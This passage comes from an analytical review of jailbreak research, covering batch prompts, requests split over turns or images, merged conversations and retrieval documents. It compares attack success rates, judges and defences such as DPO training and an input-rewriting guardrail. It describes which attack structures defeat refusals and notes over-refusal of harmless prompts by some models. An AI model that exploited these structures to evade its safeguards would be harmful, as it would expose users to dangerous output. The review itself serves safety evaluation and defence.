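These controls show that extra length does not make an already effective batch more effective, but they don't show whether the first 900 tokens matter. Testing that would require a single harmful question with the same instructions and about 900 tokens of ordinary prose, a comparison that is missing. The position results provide partial evidence. All the seven-question prompts were about equally long, yet Llama's ASR ranged from 5% to 48% depending on the harmful question's position. Total length cannot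 explain that range, but the amount of text after the harmful question still could, whether or not that text consists of questions.

The case against worked examples is stronger, mostly because of how the prompts are built. A batch contains questions without answers, so it includes no demonstrations. The model's own answers could act as demonstrations, but a harmful question in first or second place has at most one answer before it. Llama also gave no harmful answers after 12 or 128 worked examples, harmful or harmless. This is weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues ran that attack in its standard form, so its prompts also differed from the batches in their instructions.

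Of the accounts of failed refusals, the Bayesian one therefore explains the effect of batch prompts least well, because it predicts that they should not affect refusals. A defender could point to the instructions as evidence of a sort, but would then have to explain why they had so little effect on a single question.

### Two proposed causes

Kim and colleagues' first explanation concerns reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score responses and then use to train chat models. They gave four open reward models three possible replies to the same batch prompt. One reply refused everything, one refused only the harmful question, and one answered everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, the scores of both safe replies fell relative to the score for answering everything. With enough harmless questions, refusing everything scored lower than answering everything,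 but refusing only the harmful question still scored higher.

Some of this shrinkage may be plain arithmetic. Suppose a reward model scored a reply by averaging over its n answers. Two replies that differ in a single answer would then differ in score by

d / n

where d is the difference for the lone question. Reward models usually turn a difference in score into a probability of preference with the function σ from the DPO formula. With an invented d of 3, the model would prefer the refusal with a probability of 95% when the question stands alone. In a batch of twelve the difference is 0.25 and the probability 56%, barely better than indifference. Averaging also predicts that a second harmful question should widen the margin again, as Kim and colleagues found. It does not predict their other finding, that the margin holds up better when the harmful question comes last.

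It is harder to say whether the shrinking margin causes the failures. A reward model affects a chat model only through the prompts used to train the chat model. If a developer never trained on batch prompts, the scores a reward model would have given them had no influence, and the shrinking margin shows only that both kinds of model have trouble with the same arrangement. If batch prompts did appear in training, a weak margin could explain why the chat model learned so little from them. Kim and colleagues had no access to the reward models that developers used, so the four they tested are stand-ins, as they acknowledge.

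The second explanation concerns the model's internal activations. At the end of the prompt, the refusal direction (a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model refuses) weakens as the batch grows, and maths problems weaken it more than related questions do. To find where it weakens, Kim and colleagues trained two probes (simple classifiers) on Llama's activations. Both separated harmful from harmless single prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy. On batch prompts, the probe at the last token of the harmful question estimated the probability of harm at 0.907, but the estimate from the probe at the last token of the whole prompt fell from 0.846 with two questions to 0.422 with six and 0.171 with ten.

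Kim and colleagues infer that the model still detects the harmful question but that this signal fades before the reply begins. The intact reading at the question is less surprising than it sounds, because in a model like Llama the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so later questions cannot alter them. The low reading at the end may only reflect that a prompt with nine harmless questions out of ten is mostly harmless, since a probe trained on single prompts cannot indicate that one item in ten is harmful.

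Two further observations count against the idea that the model overlooks the harmful question. The model's attention to the question was higher in successful attacks than in failed ones. When Qwen3 generated written reasoning before its answer, its ASR fell only from 82% to 65%. In the example from Kim and colleagues, the reasoning labeled the question unsafe and raised the option of refusing, but the model answered anyway. A model instructed not to refuse might well behave this way, so the example fits competing objectives at least as well as a fading signal.

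### Training on five questions, testing on twelve

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair two of the models. They built 500 training examples, each with one harmful question and four ordinary ones, and varied the harmful question's position about evenly. They trained with SFT on replies that refuse only the harmful question, and separately with DPO, using a harmful reply as the rejected response. They tested the models on twelve-question prompts that combined maths problems with harmful questions different from those in training, and averaged the results over the harmful question's position.

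| Average ASR | Llama, JailbreakBench | Llama, StrongREJECT | Phi-4, JailbreakBench | Phi-4, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 41.3% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 34.5% |
| After SFT | 23.8% | 29.8% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| After DPO | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Refusals learned from DPO on five-question prompts thus carried over almost completely to prompts more than twice as long, including to the sixth through twelfth positions, which the training prompts did not have. They also carried over to other kinds of accompanying harmless question, and Llama's ASR fell to zero with all four kinds. This is good evidence that refusals can transfer to prompts with more questions, and the training took few examples. The tests included no conversations, many-shot prompts or retrieved documents, so they do not show whether training on batches helps with any other structure.

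Kim and colleagues did not train a model with DPO on the same 500 harmful questions asked one at a time, a control that would have made the result much more informative. If this training had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from extra safety training of any kind. That explanation is unlikely, because the original models had presumably seen many single-question refusals and still failed. But training on 500 new examples with a strong method differs from whatever Meta and Microsoft did.

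Kim and colleagues read the gap between SFT and DPO as support for their first explanation. They argue that SFT should have been enough if models merely lacked exposure to batch prompts, so the problem must be the weakened preference for safe replies. The formulas for the two methods suggest a simpler reason for the gap. SFT lowers the NLL of the entire reply, and most of the reply in a five-question example consists of harmless answers. DPO compares two replies. Where both contain the same harmless answers, any text before they diverge contributes equally to both sides and cancels out, which leaves more of the training signal on the refusal. DPO also shows the model what to avoid. It could beat SFT for these reasons even if lack of exposure were the whole problem.

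The internal measurements after DPO also fit poorly with the second explanation. The refusal signal for batch prompts rose from 0.147 to 0.404, on a scale where 0 is the level for a harmless single prompt and 1 the level for a harmful one. That rise closed less than a third of the gap to 1, while harmful answers almost disappeared. This makes some sense, because a model that will refuse only one question out of twelve doesn't need a full-strength refusal signal at the start of its reply.

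DPO may still have made the models refuse some harmless questions. Llama's accuracy on batches of maths problems rose slightly after DPO, from 76.4% to 78.7%, and Phi-4's fell from 94.3% to 92.5%, so neither model had learned to reject all batches. But maths problems are easy to tell from harmful requests. Every training example contained exactly one question to refuse, so a model could have learned to refuse the most suspicious item in any list. Putting a harmless question about prescriptions among eleven maths problems would test this. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports a related failure, in which training only on refusals made a model reject harmless multiple-choice questions in the same format as the harmful ones. Adding matched harmless examples fixed this without losing the safety gain.

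### Judges, baselines and ageing models

Three guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful text, decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful. Kim and colleagues' own results give a reason to worry about this. Llama Guard 4, one of the three, flagged 92% of harmful questions when they stood alone but only 27% in prompts of nine questions. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 69% to 43%, and Microsoft's from 37% to 19%. (These figures also mean that a developer cannot rely on an input filter to make up for missing refusals.)

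Kim and colleagues avoided the most obvious problem by showing the judges the original harmful question instead of the batch prompt. Harmless answers left in the response would be more likely to hide a harmful answer than to create one, so the true ASR would be higher than reported. Their validation is weaker because they compared the majority vote with another model, GPT-5.3-Chat, which gave the same verdict in 94% of cases, and no person labelled the answers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), the older GPT-4o matched human verdicts on 103 of 132 answers, and a version of Llama Guard matched them on 102. That audit deliberately included many answers on which automated judges disagreed, so its error rates are higher than usual.

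*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion: four automated judges did little better than chance when compared with human labels for 6,642 responses to various attacks, mostly unlike batch prompts. Voting did not help much because the judges often agreed on the wrong verdict. The sample was hard to judge because it contained only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. Still, the results show that judges can inflate ASR. This could also happen with batch prompts because their instructions prescribe the form of an answer, so a model could produce something that looks like compliance but contains nothing useful.

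Errors of this size would change the figures but not remove the effect. If only half of the flagged answers were harmful, the JailbreakBench average would be 31% instead of 62%, still far above the rate for questions asked alone. The ten-point gap between related and unrelated companion questions for GPT-5.3 is much less certain.

The near-zero baseline also rests on one answer per question, so it can miss rare harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) put the same 313 StrongREJECT questions to Llama 3.1 8B individually, with random sampling. The share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% with one answer each to 74.0% with 10,000 answers each. The batch may therefore make an existing, rare response common, much as Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes. A single greedy answer is still adequate for measuring typical behaviour.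 *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that it agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time in models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Kim and colleagues tested the three commercial models on 11 April 2026, and newer models have now replaced all three. The researchers also reported the problem to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the companies may have added batch prompts to their safety data since then. The April figures may be a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

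### Servers that group separate requests

Engineers also use "batching" to mean processing requests from several users at the same time, which servers often do to use their hardware efficiently. Each request remains a separate prompt, and the model never processes one user's question as part of another's prompt. The requests can affect each other only through rounding. The size of the group can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. This occasionally changes which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

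Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching prompts together changes whether a model refuses. Across three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the automated verdict changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for ordinary test questions. One reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals in different words. The review lowered the estimate to about 0.16%.

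Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety prompts were no more affected than other prompts. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. Changing which other requests shared the server made no measurable difference overall, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes in that test, 28 were in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases with software that keeps the calculation the same whatever the size of the group. In these reruns, 22 verdicts changed with the standard software and none with the modified software, which suggests that rounding caused those changes.

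Some services merge questions from several users into one prompt to save money. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied attacks on such services in which one user's text contains instructions that alter the answers to everyone else, for example by adding a link to a fraudulent website. They did not test whether the merged prompt weakens refusals. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it could, and merging could place one user's harmful question among other users' harmless ones without anyone intending it.

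## One request spread over several turns or images

A conversation can divide a harmful request across several messages so that none contains all of it, whereas a batch prompt surrounds the request with other questions. Researchers disagree about whether dividing the request weakens refusals or whether multi-turn attackers just get more attempts. Broomfield and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of division alone, by putting the same content into different structures and comparing the outcomes.

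### The same text, whole or in pieces

Broomfield and colleagues expanded a public collection of harmful requests into 4,136 instructions and disguised the harmful words. They sent each instruction either as one message or with the same text split across several shorter messages. They tested eight 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which newer models have since replaced.

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 21.0% for one turn and 24.1% for several. Although these averages are close, splitting a request over several turns made a large difference for some individual requests. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns, 8.3% worked only in a single turn, and half worked in both forms.

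Some of this disagreement could be chance, because the models sampled their answers at random. If structure made no difference and each form of a request drew a harmful answer half the time, then among the requests that succeeded at least once, a third would succeed only over several turns, a third only in one turn, and a third in both. But chance should favour neither form, and on Opus five times as many requests succeeded only over several turns as only in one. The evidence for that ratio is weak, because both percentages are exact twelfths, which suggests few successful attacks, and the standard errors of Opus's rates range from 3 to 7 percentage points. Sending each request twice in the same form would show how much disagreement chance produces.

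The averages also hide reversals between models. Some of the instructions asked for the answer in a simple cipher, others in Welsh:

| Model | Cipher, one turn | Cipher, several turns | Welsh, one turn | Welsh, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 84% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 48% | 14% |
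| GPT-4 preview | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% |

Dividing the request raised ASR for three models and lowered it for two when the answer had to be in cipher. When the answer had to be in Welsh, dividing the request lowered ASR for all five models, and the average fell from 52% to 26%. GPT-4 was one of the three models whose ASR rose with the cipher, so anyone who had tested it only with the cipher would have wrongly expected dividing the request to raise its ASR in Welsh too.

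Misunderstanding explains part of the pattern. Across all the models, requests for a cipher answer succeeded 20.2% of the time in one turn and 23.7% over several. When the model had decoded the request correctly, the rates were 38.6% and 54.1%. Models seem to have misunderstood divided requests slightly more often, but to have complied more often when they did understand them. The second comparison is not properly matched, since a model may understand different requests in each form.

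The experiment is a limited test of transfer because both forms were disguised, so neither resembled the plain single question that dominates known safety data. The main results therefore show how dividing a request affects a refusal that a disguise has already weakened. Broomfield and colleagues left out undisguised requests because these had almost never succeeded in provisional tests. They give no figures, but splitting an undisguised request apparently did little to defeat these models' refusals.

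In the divided version, the model also replies after each message, and its replies stay in the conversation, so it has cooperated several times by the time the last piece arrives. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, harmless replies count as evidence for further good behaviour, but a run of helpful replies could equally make the model more likely to help again. Replacing the intermediate replies with a fixed, neutral acknowledgement would separate the effect of the turns from the effect of what the model said in them.

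### One image or several

To test models that accept images, Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions and put the harmful wording into images of text, either in one image or split across several. The attack success rate averaged 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several. The table also gives the rates for the same instructions in plain English text.

| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
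|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4% | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 8.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.2% | 50.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

Several images were clearly more dangerous than one for the Claude and GPT models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the difference was negligible, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash it was reversed. (The paper's text gives Flash's single-image rate as 47.3%, which doesn't change the direction.)

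Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers at similar average rates to prompts with several images, but they reacted in opposite ways to a colour code that some of the prompts required them to decode. Sonnet's rate was 25% without the code and 1% with it, while GPT-4o mini's was 2–4% without it and 46% with it. For single images, Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate was 72% on a white background and 28% on a coloured one, a larger change than the average effect of adding images in any of the six models. Safety training examples with harmful text on a white background might therefore do little to prevent harmful answers to the same text on a coloured one.

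These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. Broomfield and colleagues ran each image prompt three times and counted any answer that scored above zero for harm as a success. This raises all the rates, but it applies to every structure equally, so it shouldn't favour one over another. On colour-coded prompts with several images, GPT-4o's ASR was 50%, while its average harm score was only 0.20 out of 1. Its 86% ASR on Welsh instructions in a single image is hard to interpret. A separate check found that it had properly understood only 3.6% of such instructions, so most of those successes can hardly be answers to the question.

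The models rank differently on harmless prompts in the same formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest ASR on the harmful prompts, 13%, but it also refused 69.44% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o had an ASR of 44% and refused only 12.78% of the harmless prompts. Sonnet's low ASR is therefore poor evidence that its refusals transferred to images, since it seems to have refused many prompts in unusual formats whether or not they were harmful.

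Broomfield and colleagues suggest that such over-refusal arises where a format, such as a cipher, is common in safety data but rare in the rest of the training data. If they are right, a model may fail to refuse harmful requests in a structure that its safety data lacked. It may also refuse harmless requests in a structure that appeared mainly in harmful ones during training, as happened with multiple-choice questions in *When Choices Become Risks*.

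### Rewriting the input before judging it

Broomfield and colleagues used the idea of equivalent inputs to build a guardrail, which is software that screens a model's inputs or outputs. It uses a model to rewrite the whole input, including images, as one plain English instruction. The protected model answers this instruction, and an automated judge checks whether the answer is a refusal. If so, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original input.

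With GPT-4o in both roles, the guardrail cut ASR from 44% to 6% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used NVIDIA toolkit that has a model check each message against a list of rules, had a similar ASR of 7% but rejected 42% of the harmless prompts.

GPT-4o must have been able to understand the requests in most of the images, since it could restate them in English. It refused most of these requests once they were in English, but the original arrangement didn't trigger those refusals. For requests like these, the model needs to apply the refusals it already has to more kinds of input, and a developer doesn't need to teach it about more kinds of harm.

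However, the original prompts also told the model how to answer, and a rewrite that keeps only the core request can drop those instructions as well as change the arrangement. The guardrail may therefore remove what Wei and colleagues call a competing objective along with the unfamiliar format. An experimenter could check this by rewriting the images as text while keeping the instructions.

The test also covered only one model and the two image attacks that had worked best against it, and it didn't include requests divided over several turns. A long conversation would be harder to compress into one instruction without losing the part that matters. The guardrail also takes a lot of extra computation, because even a harmless input goes through a rewrite, a trial answer and a refusal check before the model gives its final answer.

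For divided text, Broomfield and colleagues tested ordinary filters instead. A simple filter built on GPT-4 blocked every divided request but let through 14.1% of the same requests when each was sent in a single message. Division itself may not be what made the requests easier to catch, because the researchers counted a conversation as blocked if the filter flagged any one of its messages. The filter therefore had many chances to catch a divided request and only one to catch an undivided request. The dispute about turns involves the same problem, except that the attacker gets the extra chances.

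### The case that turns matter

An experimenter can attribute a difference in ASR to turns only if both structures have the same content, the same number of attempts and the same method of judging answers. The two studies most often cited as evidence for an effect of turns don't meet all of these conditions.

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to try to get harmful answers from versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened with four different defences. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked. They obtained harmful answers to between 51.7% and 87.9% of the requests, depending on the defence.

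Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three defences whose models were public. They counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. Even so, the success rates were 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%, each at least 19 points below the human rate for the same defence. This is strong evidence that a defence can look safe in automated single-turn tests and still fail against a determined person.

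The study by Li and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the effect of multiple turns, because its human red-teamers also wrote different prompts from the automated attacks and could adapt to what the model said. Li and colleagues report that 91.62% of the successful attempts took more than one turn. But the red-teamers were free to keep going, so this figure doesn't show how many attempts could have succeeded in a single message. The researchers warn against a one-to-one comparison with the automated attacks, and suggest limiting red-teamers to a single turn or condensing successful conversations into one prompt.

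*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long. Their advantage over single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single-turn attacks were least successful, six-turn conversations raised ASR by up to 44.8 points.

The two sets of prompts have matching aims but different wording, because different attack generators wrote them. Song and colleagues also kept only conversations that succeeded in at least three-quarters of their trials against four open models, so their collection contains proven attacks. Another problem with the 44.8-point figure is that categories chosen for having the lowest scores on one test will tend to score higher on another, because some of the low scores were bad luck.

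A smaller experiment in the same study avoids part of this selection. Song and colleagues had their generators turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations.

| Model | Original request, one turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gaps are much smaller here, and for Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. The comparison still favours conversations, because it compares a bare request with text from a model trained to write attacks, so I expect the turns alone to have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

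### Conversations folded into one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) carried out the second of those suggestions in *One-Shot is Enough*. They merged the user's messages in each of the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published into a single prompt, using three fixed formats. They compared the merged prompts with the original conversations on four models.

| Model | Conversation | Merged prompt, three formats | Best of the three formats |
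|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The headline result, a gain of up to 17.5 points for merged prompts, comes from the last column. That column counts an attack as successful if any of the three formats worked, which gives the merged prompts three attempts and the conversation only one. With one fixed format, the change ranged from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 14.3. Merging therefore kept most of the attack's effectiveness, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the model, much as in Broomfield and colleagues' experiment.

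Even the fixed-format comparison may understate how well the conversations work. The red-teamers wrote their later messages in response to a different model's replies, and when those messages are replayed to GPT-4o, they can't be adapted to its answers as live red-teamers would adapt them. The judge also saw only the final reply of each conversation, but the whole answer to each merged prompt. Merged prompts can also produce less severe answers at a similar ASR. Merging reduced the share of answers with the maximum harm score from 16.0% to about 11% for Llama, and from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9% for GPT-4o mini.

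Ha and colleagues show that an attack can work without turn boundaries. This doesn't establish that refusals learned from single questions cover conversations, because a conversation merged into one message still contains several requests. That makes it a kind of batch prompt, and Kim and colleagues found that refusals often fail in those. Both the original conversation and the merged version may have structures missing from the safety data.

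### Retries and search budget

Conversations also give an attacker more opportunities. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a single-turn attack works 5% of the time, and a conversational attack that sends ten messages works 40% of the time. Ten separate attempts with the single-turn attack would also succeed at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the conversational attack has no advantage when both send the same number of messages.

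The formula overstates the effect of retrying when some requests are harder than others. If half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average for one attempt is still 5%, but ten attempts succeed on only 33% of the requests. Song and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On DeepSeek's 7B model, with a GPT model as judge, their conversations had an ASR of 26.6% with one try, 66.5% with five and 77.9% with ten. Independent attempts with equal chances would have given 79% with five tries and 95% with ten. Even so, retries alone nearly tripled the rate, a larger effect than most of the differences between one turn and several.

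*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that published ASRs for a single attempt shouldn't be ranked alongside ASRs for the best of many attempts. The two measure different things, and repeated sampling can raise the ASR of any attack on a model whose responses are sampled randomly.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for five published methods of attacking models through conversation. It first gave each method the budget its inventors had used, up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then limited every method to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, it replaced each method's own judge with a panel of three judges who had to agree. The table gives the results on 159 harmful requests for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

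| Method | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With the two changes, Chain of Attack drops from first place to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. Requiring three judges to agree probably discards some real successes, so the figures in the last column may be too low, but that column is still a better basis for ranking the methods than the first column.

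Results can differ between judges even more than this. When Song and colleagues ran an older set of conversations on GPT-5, the ASR was 0.6% with one judge and 51.9% with another.

After both changes, X-Teaming and Crescendo remain the strongest methods on GPT-5. Both write each new message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang, Wei and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the two methods succeed. If so, conversations may be dangerous largely because they give the attacker feedback. But an attacker can also get feedback from separate single-turn attempts, by reading each refusal and trying a better prompt in a new conversation. The main experiments in *MT-JailBench* include no single-turn attacks, so they can't separate the effect of multiple turns from the effects of feedback and persistence.

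### A comparison that isolates structure

Broomfield and colleagues' text experiment meets the three conditions best, since it used the same user text and the same judge for both forms and gave neither extra retries. The average effect was small and changed direction between models and answer formats. In the studies with much larger gaps, content, attempts or judging also differed. Dividing a request therefore probably doesn't have one general effect on refusals, but turns can still matter. Testing only single messages would have missed 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, and testing only conversations would have missed 8.3%.

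A better test would start with plain requests whose parts make sense on their own, so that the experimenter doesn't have to disguise them. The experimenter would send each request in three ways: whole, in pieces over several turns, and in the same pieces within one message. The third version would show whether any effect comes from the turn boundaries or from dividing the text. Every version would get the same number of fresh attempts, and the judge would see only the original request and the relevant part of the answer. Harmless requests divided in the same way would be the controls.

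## Long contexts and sets of documents

Most of the text in a long prompt is reference material. A user attaches a contract, or a search tool returns five web pages, and the request itself takes up a sentence or two. The Bayesian account and mismatched generalization make different predictions about whether harmless documents should weaken refusals if the safety data contained few such documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a fair test because the documents usually come from an ordinary search and were not chosen to mislead the model.

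### Harmful answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A standard keyword search picked the paragraphs, and the prompt told the model to answer only from them. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

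Wikipedia has articles on weapons and malware, so the search might simply have found dangerous text. To check, An and colleagues had two models label the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the tested models. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set |
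|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe sets do more damage, but they are rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

so about 82% of its unsafe answers came from safe sets. Labelling errors could hardly overturn this. Suppose safe sets had no effect at all and left the model at 0.3%, while unsafe sets kept their rate of 31.5%. About 29% of the sets would then have to be unsafe to produce an overall rate of 9.2%, more than five times as many as the labels indicate.

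An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, a model used a passage on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the models added their own knowledge even though the prompt prohibited this. Those cases matter most for transfer, because the model already had the harmful knowledge and had withheld it when asked the question on its own.

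Gemma-7B's low rate, which makes it look like an exception, probably reflects poor reading more than good refusals, because the model also declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined only 3.8% of the harmless questions and answered more of them correctly than any other model, so its refusals seem to have carried over. It is unknown whether Anthropic had trained it on prompts with documents.

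Attacks can also fail to transfer. An and colleagues used an automated search to find strings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions in prompts without documents. Most of these strings stopped working when the prompt contained documents. A developer who tests a model only without documents can therefore miss weaknesses that appear with them, and may also find weaknesses that don't matter in a RAG system.

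The experiment does not show which part of the RAG prompt weakens the refusals, because the instruction changed along with the documents. Unsafe answers were about as common when the instruction also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, so the restriction to the documents is probably not the cause. The remaining possible causes are the subject of the documents, their length, and the task of answering from a text.

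### What the documents are about

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search. They asked five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random articles on harmless subjects. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

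Harmful responses were most frequent in every model when the articles contained the answer. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, the rate of harmful responses stayed near or below the no-document level for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, rose slightly for Phi-4, and rose clearly only for Qwen 2.5. All five models behaved most safely with random articles, which is evidence against the idea that extra text weakens refusals whatever its topic.

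This is good evidence that length alone is not enough, but two things weaken it. The prompts told the models to answer only from the documents, so a model given articles about birds and gardens could decline because they didn't contain the answer. Such refusals did become more common with random articles, and they don't show that the model recognised the request as harmful. The articles also differed in length. In the one example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print in detail, the on-topic articles run to 33,864 characters and the random ones to 8,261.

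On-topic articles did less damage here than An and colleagues' safe sets, probably because the screening was stricter. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if its on-topic articles gave no direct support for an answer, whereas a safe paragraph in the earlier study could still contain useful facts. The questions also differed, and many of the newer ones require particular facts from particular articles. A small model may not have learned those facts, in which case it couldn't reveal them. A larger model might reveal more when given the same articles.

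Web pages that argue against a harmful act can also weaken refusals. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and rated each page's stance, from warning against the act to helping with it. Eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters then fetched a page and answered the request. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

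| Page that the model fetched | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 |
| On-topic, warning against the act | 2.25 |
| On-topic, helping with the act | 2.91 |
| On-topic, all attitudes | 2.66 |

Pages with warnings raised the score in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. The answers often contained harmful details that were not on the page, so those details must have come from the model. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models refused again. The researchers conclude that text on a harmful topic activates related knowledge in the model, even if the text condemns the act.

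The off-topic comparison is cleaner than the one in *RAG-Safety-Bench* because the request and the fetching step stayed the same. It still has the problem of innocent refusals, since the prompt asked for an answer based on the page. Among the commercial models, warnings added only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused nearly everything to begin with, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. All of these models have since been replaced.

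### Tools, timing and the number of documents

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model was a simple agent that decided when to search and what query to use. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82% without retrieval, 65% with Wikipedia and 61–62% with web search. When safety instructions were added to the retrieval setups, it refused 75–82%. The instructions helped Mistral 7B less, raising its refusal rate with retrieval from 47–57% to 55–70%, compared with 86% without retrieval.

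The two studies that varied the number of documents both found that the first could have a large effect, but their results differ on the effect of adding more. An and colleagues found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour considerably and that more paragraphs made unsafe answers more likely. Yu and colleagues found that one document caused most of the drop in refusals, while up to ten documents per search and four rounds of searching added little. However, their models received the first document together with search tools and an agent's instructions, while later documents added only text. The tools and instructions may therefore have caused part of the initial drop. Testing an agent whose search returned nothing would measure their effect.

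The evidence is mixed on whether calling a tool weakens refusals by itself. Nawal and colleagues' off-topic pages required the same tool call as the on-topic ones but left harm at the same level as no page, which suggests that the call itself does little. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) gave image-handling models tools for tasks such as zooming in on a picture and tagging it. Every leading model tested was less safe with tools, and failures to refuse rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms (enough to take a failure rate of 10% to about 17%). Tools like these inspect a picture the model already has, so outside documents can't explain the whole drop in safety.

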